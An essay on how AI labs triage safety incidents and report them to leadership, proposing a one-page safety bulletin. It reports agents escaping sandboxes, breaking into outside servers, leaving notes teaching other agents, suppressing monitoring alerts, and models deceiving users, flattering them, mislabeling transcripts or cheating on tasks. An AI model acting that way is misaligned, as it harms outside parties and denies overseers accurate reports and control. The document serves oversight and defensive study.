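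Compilers also have to agree on what counts as one incident. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's agents hit a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June. One team might log this as one incident and another as 16,000, so adding their totals would be meaningless. Some counts also have no usable denominator. Common Dreams describes a study that gathered nearly 700 cases of scheming by AI agents from posts on X and found that they had become almost five times as frequent in about six months. Agents may well have been behaving worse, but more people were probably also using them and posting about them.

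Even a good incident rate counts a model that tries to get past a restriction and gives up the same as one that takes over a server. A report therefore needs a severity scale with examples of each level. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the most severe incident OpenAI had seen. Knowing that probably helps a reader judge the other incidents more than knowing how many there were.

### A worked triage

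Suppose a lab collects 40,000 signals in a quarter and 40 of them are severe. An automated screen catches 90 percent of the severe ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The table compares this setting of the screen with a stricter one.

| | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | Catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Severe signals flagged | 36 | 28 |
| Other signals flagged | 1,998 | 400 |
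| Total for people to review | 2,034 | 428 |
| Severe signals missed | 4 | 12 |

At the first setting, the screen removes 95 percent of the items, but only about one in 57 of those left is severe. A reviewer could easily work a whole day without seeing a severe item, and might then dismiss the first one that appears. If reviewers recognize nine out of ten severe items, 32 of the original 40 make it through both the screen and the review.

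At 15 minutes an item, reviewing 2,034 items takes about 509 hours, or 13 weeks of one person's time. The stricter setting needs only 107 hours but misses eight more severe incidents. Catching each of those eight takes about 200 extra reviews, or 50 hours. That seems worthwhile if a severe incident means a break-in at another company. Choosing the setting means deciding how much risk to accept, so somebody senior should do it, but in practice it could easily fall to whoever configures the software.

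A fast screen doesn't guarantee a fast response either. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent found a way out of its sandbox. According to Parekh, monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two more hours to stop the training run. OpenAI's August plan had allowed 30 minutes for severe alerts.

### Estimating what the screen missed

In the first setting, the screen discards 37,966 signals, and nobody knows that four of them are severe. Reviewers can estimate that number by reading a random sample of the discarded signals and scaling up the count of severe ones. If they read 10,000 and find one severe signal, the estimate is 1 × 37,966 / 10,000, or about four.

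A smaller sample is far less useful. A random 1,000 items would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of the four. If the pile held *D* severe signals, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them with a probability of about (1 − 1,000/37,966)^*D*, which stays above 5 percent until *D* passes 112. A compiler could therefore truthfully write that reviewers had sampled 1,000 discarded signals and found nothing severe, even if the screen had discarded three times as many severe incidents as it caught. Most leaders would find that statement reassuring.

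Other ways of looking take less work. If the screen gives each signal a score, reviewers can read everything that just missed the cutoff and a random sample of the rest. They can also run a second screen that works differently and estimate the total from the overlap, as a leader can with two reporting routes. If the first screen found 36 severe signals and the second finds 30, including 27 that the first also found, the estimate is 36 × 30 / 27, or 40.

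None of these methods can find a signal that is missing from the set being searched. Anthropic's scan of 141,000 transcripts left out a set that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while assembling transcripts METR had requested, and this led to the fourth incident, which dated from January. Sampling the original 141,000 again would not have revealed it.

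Anthropic then widened its search to the 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the search worked, but four cases are a small test, and staff already knew what those cases looked like.

### AI systems as links in the chain

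One person spending 15 minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need more than a thousand years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little choice but to use a model. Claude was therefore judging records of Claude's own behavior. In a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Claude also reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models. An AI system may now do a task and report on how it went, and another may shorten that report for a manager.

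A model may not pass on bad news more honestly than a middle manager would, even though it has no income or promotion to protect. Developers train models partly on what people approve of, and people don't always approve of bad news. Experiments have found several ways in which models distort what they pass on.

One problem is overgeneralization. In a 2025 article in *Royal Society Open Science*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined whether 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models made broader claims than their sources. A summary might turn "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients." DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Asking the models to be accurate seems to have made them overgeneralize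 more.

This habit of overgeneralizing could make the news in an incident report sound worse or better than it is. "Nine of 43 runs with the safeguards off" could become "the model attacks outsiders," and "the scan found no other severe incidents" could become "there were no other severe incidents." Developers have since replaced all the models in the study, so the percentages are probably out of date. But the newer models in the study tended to overgeneralize more than the older ones, so the problem may not have gone away.

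Models also tend to flatter their users. Fortune (2026) covers a Stanford study in *Science* that tested models from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. When people described their own conduct, the models endorsed it about 50 percent more often than other people did. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's research on advice, which found that Claude was sycophantic in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, the two exceptions to a generally lower rate. These studies are about personal advice, so they are only indirect evidence about reports on work. Still, an executive who asks a model to confirm that testing went well is inviting it to agree, as the yes men Prendergast describes would.

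The evidence on whether models admit their own failures is more direct. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published estimates of how often its models deceived users, for example by claiming to have finished a task that they hadn't. In conversations typical of ordinary ChatGPT use, this happened in 4.8 percent of responses from an older model, o3, and 2.1 percent from GPT-5's reasoning version. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. A leader who heard only the 4.8 percent figure would have a much better opinion of o3 than one who heard only the 87 percent figure.

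In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described a way to make such admissions more likely. They trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a confession saying where it had broken its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a failure didn't reduce the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. It didn't misbehave in every case, so the share of violations it failed to admit must be higher. The result is still encouraging, and the method resembles the immunity that American pilots get for reporting their own mistakes.

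Deliberate distortion would be harder to fix. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed frontier models in simulated high-stakes jobs, and in some cases the models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened afterward. Mislabeling is especially worrying for triage because a severe incident labeled harmless is discarded right away. The researchers built these scenarios to look for failures, so the results do not measure how common such behavior is in real work.

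METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary that appears to be machine-written, mentions an agent that cheated on a task and then widened a confidence interval to make the result "look plausible." This detail may be inaccurate, because models can introduce errors when they summarize.

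A model can also be honest and still report the wrong things. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tried had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize, and someone compiling a report for executives has to make the same choices.

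Small losses of information add up as a report passes through a chain of models, as they do when it passes through a chain of managers. Unlike a Soviet district office, a lab can keep the complete original record at little cost, so anyone who doubts a summary can ask a different model for another one or read the transcript.

### Which examples the reader sees

A leader who receives a report of 32 severe incidents still won't read 32 transcripts. The compiler will choose perhaps three or four as illustrations, much as party officials chose typical quotations for a svodka, and the leader will probably remember these longer than any percentage. A monitoring system that catches 60 percent of problems can supply four impressive examples of problems it caught as easily as one that catches 99 percent.

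METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is a good example. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. It argued that known misalignment was unlikely to do much harm, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. It also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, models might be better at acting covertly, or recognize tests more often, than it believed.

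For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of the section named in their title, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Both versions gave the same overall rating, but someone who read only the public one would have had more confidence in the safeguards.

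Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, and it let METR read them and publish its conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal report alone, so they too saw only the examples that someone at Anthropic had selected.

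The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." A leader told only that Anthropic and METR both rated the risk as low would miss this disagreement. It matters because models keep becoming more capable, so a rating that depends on their limited capabilities could be out of date with the next release.

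The choice of examples can also change what kind of problem a leader sees. In Anthropic's four break-ins, a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet during tests that it had been told were simulations. An executive who reads about the misconfiguration will probably want better security, while one who reads the transcripts, in which Claude discounted evidence that its targets were real, will worry more about the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins both to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A bulletin with room for only one example would probably leave out one of these causes.

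Numbers can mislead in similar ways. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and found that its summary of a staff survey had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also criticized the survey's sample size, and a single answer matters more in a smaller survey. As in October, METR agreed that the risk in question was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

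In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

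Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a more basic obstacle in AI companies' failure to make standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. Anthropic's executives, unlike the public, could ask for the 1.97 figure, but only if someone had told them the estimate was so close to 2.

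## Designing a safety bulletin for AI lab leadership

A safety bulletin for an AI lab could be a single page of requests for decisions, sent every week to the same few leaders, who would have to answer. Nobody has tested this design as a whole. In the table, "measured" means researchers have studied the problem or the feature in other organizations. "Cases" means the failure has happened somewhere, which shows that the problem is real but not that the remedy works. "Inference" means the only support is reasoning.

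| Feature | Failure it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Only the board's safety committee can remove the editor | Wuhan's disease centers answered to the local officials an outbreak would embarrass | Cases |
| Several separate sources | Few employees use hotlines | Measured |
| The warning in its original words | Shuttle reviews dropped the figures for O-ring damage | Cases |
| Lines for confidence and dissent | The shuttle program manager never heard that engineers had objected | Cases |
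| A named decision and a date | A Credit Suisse committee discussed Archegos without setting a deadline | Cases |
| A limit of one page | Archegos reached the board on page 47 of the appendices | Cases |
| Directors get the same page as executives | OpenAI's directors learned of a model test in a hallway | Cases |
| The editor vouches for unnamed reporters | Directors discount anonymous complaints | Problem measured, remedy inferred |
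| A test stops if nobody answers in time | Silence works as permission | Inference |
| No use of the bulletin to discipline staff | Soviet police questioned people for the kind of remarks the svodki recorded | Cases |
| Planted test reports | Reporting lines break without anyone noticing | Measured |

### Who writes it and from what

The editor should be able to read an agent's transcript without help. The chief executive could ask for the editor's removal, but the board's safety committee would decide after hearing from the editor in private. This protects the editor only if the directors can enforce a decision the chief executive opposes. OpenAI's directors could not do so in 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman and he returned as chief executive within days.

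Editors can have bad incentives too. Chinese researchers earn bonuses when a leader comments on their reports, and the Urals police had to show that their districts were dangerous. So the editor's pay shouldn't depend on how many alarms the bulletin raises or on how leaders receive them. A fixed term with a guaranteed job afterward would also help, though this is inference.

A hotline alone would miss most of what staff know. The Ethics Resource Center (2010) found that only 3% of reports of internal misconduct came through company hotlines. The figure is old and isn't about AI models, but it suggests that the editor should collect concerns wherever people already raise them. Any manager who closes a safety concern could send the editor two lines describing it and explaining why they closed it. The editor would also draw on automated alerts, embedded assessors, outside security researchers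 and a random sample of the alerts the lab's screening software discarded.

Every item has the same fields, so a compiler can't omit the awkward part without leaving a visible gap. The person who raised the warning sees the page before it goes out and can object in the dissent line. China's 1953 rules for Xinhua reporters similarly let provincial leaders object to a report but not block it.

### A bulletin and its softened version

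In this invented example, agents at a lab have logged in to a payroll server during a test. The right-hand column shows what a team leader facing a release deadline might send instead.

| | Bulletin | Softened version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agents logged in to the payroll server | Network configuration issue in testing |
| Original words | "It's not supposed to know that server exists. It found a password in an old log, got in, and left a note telling the next agent how to do it." (Test engineer, March 3) | Engineers noticed unexpected network activity during routine tests. |
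| Evidence | 14 logins in 3 of 220 test runs, March 1–3. The server does not record which files a user opens, so nobody knows what the agents read. | The activity affected about 1 percent of runs. There is no evidence that agents read payroll data. |
| Confidence | High that the agents logged in. Low that a new password will keep them out. | The team has identified the cause. |
| Earlier sightings | A contractor reported a similar note on February 12. The team closed the report as a known quirk. | |
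| Dissent | The head of testing thinks a new password is enough, and that stopping would delay the release by four days. The engineer expects the agents to find another password. | The team discussed several options and has changed the password. |
| Decision asked for | Should these tests stop until engineers have cut the server off from the test network? The chief executive must answer by noon on March 5. With no answer, the tests stop. | None. The team will continue to monitor. |

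Nothing in the softened version is false, but without the agent's note, three runs out of 220 look like a rare accident. The note means later agents may have learned from the first one, so the number of such runs could grow quickly. "There is no evidence" is accurate only because the server keeps no record of what users read. The chief executive would have learned from the missing February report that the problem was at least 19 days old and that somebody had already dismissed it once.

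The softened version also hides from the chief executive that someone weighed the risk against a four-day delay and chose to continue the tests. A chief executive who read the full bulletin and let the tests continue would be overruling a warning, but the softened version reaches them without the warning.

### Who receives it and who must answer

The editor sends the page at the same time to the chief executive, the head of research, whoever runs security day to day, and the directors on the safety committee. Sending it only to the chief executive would be a mistake, because other executives at OpenAI reportedly made many of the daily security decisions.

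University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research in which members of corporate audit committees found anonymous allegations less credible than identical signed ones. The directors often chose not to investigate the anonymous allegations, especially when an allegation threatened their own reputations. strategy+business reports that directors were willing to spend an average of about $24,000 investigating a hypothetical complaint of fraudulent financial reporting if it was anonymous and $40,000 if it was signed.

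A lab could reduce this problem by having the editor learn who the reporter is, keep the name private and describe the reporter to directors as, for example, "an engineer who ran the test." No study seems to have tested this arrangement. Reporters would have to trust the editor, so the lab would still need a fully anonymous route for people who don't.

The leader must answer in writing with a yes, a no or a request for specific further information. A refusal must give a reason and say what evidence would change the leader's mind. Stalin dismissed Pavel Fitin's 1941 warning of a German invasion without saying what evidence would persuade him. The reporter and the directors get a copy of the answer. The deadline for answering could be two days for a severe problem and two weeks for a mild one.

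A duty to answer would not by itself have changed the outcome when two OpenAI employees emailed warnings to executives, because the executives did answer. But under this design the directors would have read both the warnings and the executives' refusal, though they might still have agreed with the executives.

OpenAI has a 30-minute limit for settling severe alerts and says it is also working on a way to end tests automatically when the people on call do not respond. The bulletin would extend this rule to executives, giving them days instead of minutes to answer before a test is stopped.

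### Measuring whether it works

A bulletin can come out on time for years without informing leaders, as happened with the tsar's monthly mood reports. The simplest way to check whether a bulletin works is to measure the time between when a person or a monitor first records a problem and when someone with the authority to act decides what to do.

According to OpenAI's timeline, an internal team noticed activity on the agents' message board about two weeks after the first note appeared on May 12, 2026, and the company took another 55 days to begin containing the agents. If the on-call staff's June 27 decision to let the test continue counts as a response, the 55 days become 32. A lab that measures its response time has to decide in advance whose decisions count as a response.

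Response times also have to account for unsettled problems. If eight problems took five days each and two are still open after 60, an average of only the settled ones is five days and leaves out the two longest delays. Leaders could also improve their times by rejecting every problem immediately, so directors should read a sample of the rejections. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, a study of internal reporting at American public companies, also measured how often managers opened the reports and how their reviews turned out. A lab could easily record both.

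#### Planted reports

Soltes (2018) tested corporate hotlines in *The Difficulty of Being Good* by sending four inquiries about possible misconduct to each of nearly 250 firms. A fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. More than 90 percent answered promptly. Thirteen percent explicitly discouraged anonymity, and these firms tended to show signs of weak internal controls.

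Planted reports are therefore good at finding broken equipment but less good at showing whether anyone acts on a report. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year that nobody adequately investigated. More than seven calls over two years concerned a single scheme that cost the company over $100,000. Properly investigating the first call might have held the loss to $7,000.

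At a lab, a director could write the test reports without telling the editor or the executives, then compare the original wording with what appeared in the bulletin. Some tests should be awkward, such as one that questions a release date, because everybody forwards the easy ones. A few successes prove little, since a channel that loses a quarter of all reports would still deliver ten out of ten about 6 percent of the time. But too many tests would lead people to assume that a real warning is a drill.

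#### Tracing incidents back

Another check is to take incidents discovered by other means and see whether anyone had reported them. The inspector general of the US health department did this for patient harm in hospitals. Reviewers had examined the records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 cases of harm. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that investigators asked hospitals about 266 of these cases, and that 49 percent were missing from the hospitals' own reporting and monitoring systems. It was unclear whether those systems had captured another 16 percent. According to TechTarget, an earlier study found that 86 percent were missing.

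HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that when staff did not record an event, it was often because they did not think of it as harm or because recording it was not standard practice. OpenAI's account of its break-in suggests similar reasons. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and even fewer led to improvements. A hospital could not have found these problems by counting reports alone.

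A lab would trace each incident back through its logs, messages and closed tickets, then record whether nobody had seen the problem, somebody saw it and said nothing, a manager dropped the report, or a leader overruled it, because each failure needs a different fix. The lab should include minor incidents, since investigators who look only at disasters are prone to hindsight bias. Labs may have many incidents to study. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

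#### Estimating what nobody reported

Tracing misses problems that never came to light. Leaders can estimate the total number of problems, including those nobody found, from the overlap between two reporting channels. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. Suppose that in one quarter staff reports reveal 60 problems, automated monitoring reveals 40, and 12 appear on both lists. Staff found 12 of the 40 problems that monitoring found, or 30 percent. If they also found 30 percent of all problems, the total is 60 / 0.3, or 200. If the two channels find *a* and *b* problems and share *m*, the estimated total is *ab* / *m*.

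The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different problems, so both channels missed about 112 of the estimated 200. But the overlap of 12 is small enough that chance could have skewed this estimate, and the true total could be anywhere from roughly 120 to 280.

The estimate also assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a problem's chance of being on the other. This is probably false at a lab, because some problems are easy for everyone to see. Suppose there are 200 problems, half easy and half awkward. Staff report 50 of the easy ones and 10 of the awkward ones, while monitoring finds 35 and 5. The lists still have 60 and 40 entries, but the expected overlap rises to 18 and the estimate falls to 133. Leaders would think they were missing about 50 problems when they were missing 118.

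The estimate can also be too high. If engineers don't report problems they think the monitors have caught, fewer problems appear on both lists, which raises the estimate. The editor can also miss matches between the lists. Missing three of the 12 shared problems would raise the estimate from 200 to 267.

Easy problems are probably the bigger influence, so a lab should treat the figure as a minimum. It would be most useful for comparing quarters, as long as the channels stay the same. Applying the method to a lab's safety reports is an inference.

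### Written warnings in court

Company lawyers may dislike all of this, and their concern is reasonable. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The California Department of Justice alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It is also asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

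A bulletin could supply strong evidence for such a case. When the story of the two employees' emails broke in September, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the headline would be "Exhibit One" in any suit over harm from OpenAI's agents (Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). A dated bulletin recording the chief executive's refusal would be even more damaging. Plaintiffs have already used OpenAI's candor against it. Boone notes that the lawsuit cites the company's own disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts.

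In one cautionary case, a tip to the ethics hotline at Chemours, a chemical company, led to the departure of its chief executive and chief financial officer, two federal investigations and a shareholder lawsuit, according to The D&O Diary (2025). The company said its internal review had found no material misstatements.

Keeping nothing in writing protects a lab less than it seems to. California faults OpenAI for failing to act on warnings, not for recording them. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Attorney General Bonta's charge that the company "disregarded red flags." Investigators can also demand whatever records exist, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced such a demand in September. In its later complaint,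 the state criticizes OpenAI for answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Plaintiffs evidently don't need a bulletin to bring a case, either. In November four nonprofits sued five AI developers, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws on newspaper reports of the incidents.

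A dated record can also help a defendant. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report says it detected suspicious activity on July 19 and informed Hugging Face the next day. A bulletin from that week, with leaders' answers on it, would be good evidence of who knew what. American law also rewards effective compliance systems. Soltes notes that a company facing prosecution could have its fine cut by up to 95 percent if it already had such a system, including an anonymous reporting line. That reduction applies to criminal sentencing, so it wouldn't help OpenAI against California's civil suit.

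California's claims are still allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Whatever the court decides, a written record mostly hurts a company that rejects warnings for reasons it would not want to explain. Executives may still prefer to have no record, because one that benefits the company can also get them fired, so the board, not the executives, should insist on the bulletin.

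Sending the bulletin through a lab's lawyers might not keep it out of court, because legal privilege generally protects legal advice, not the underlying facts. The lawyers would also have a strong motive to soften the wording. Legislators could protect safety reports directly, as Congress did for some hospital reports in 2005. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that the program that law created had fallen short in helping hospitals learn from one another, so legal protection may help but is not enough.

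### Leaks, fatigue, delay and fear

The replies to the remaining objections are mostly inference.

Employees might be tempted to leak a bulletin, but conversations can leak too. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a conference room. The editor can keep technical details that would help an attacker in a separate file. The bulletin should also stay off any system that the lab's own AI agents can read or alter, because some agents have already suppressed alerts. The most likely leaker is probably an employee whose warning leaders dismissed, and giving that employee a reasoned answer would reduce the risk.

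Alarm fatigue is a good reason for the one-page limit. Even three items a week means more than 150 decisions a year. The limit also lets the editor bury items, so the page should state how many were left out, and directors should be able to read all of those. If leaders reject nearly every item, either the editor's threshold is too low or the leaders aren't taking the warnings seriously. Directors can find out which by reading some of the rejected items.

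A weekly bulletin delays news by an average of three and a half days, which is far too slow for a break-in. Severe alerts should go straight to the people on call, and every issue should include a reminder of this so that nobody holds an urgent warning until Friday. The bulletin is for warnings like the one in late May. If that sighting had appeared in a bulletin by June 2, leaders would have had 39 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This assumes the team would have reported the sighting and the leaders would have understood it.

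Staff may fear that a system for collecting warnings will also collect information about them. OpenAI reportedly searched the phones of researchers it later dismissed, so it would be hard to reassure staff there with a promise. The editor could refuse to search private messages, record opinions about leaders or give managers the names of people who report problems. The best model is pilots' immunity for honest mistakes, which excludes deliberate wrongdoing, as a lab's version would also have to. Some monitoring is unavoidable, because the editor would still need to see which employee started a test or changed a setting. The specimen page includes what the contractor reported in February but omits the name of the person who closed the report.
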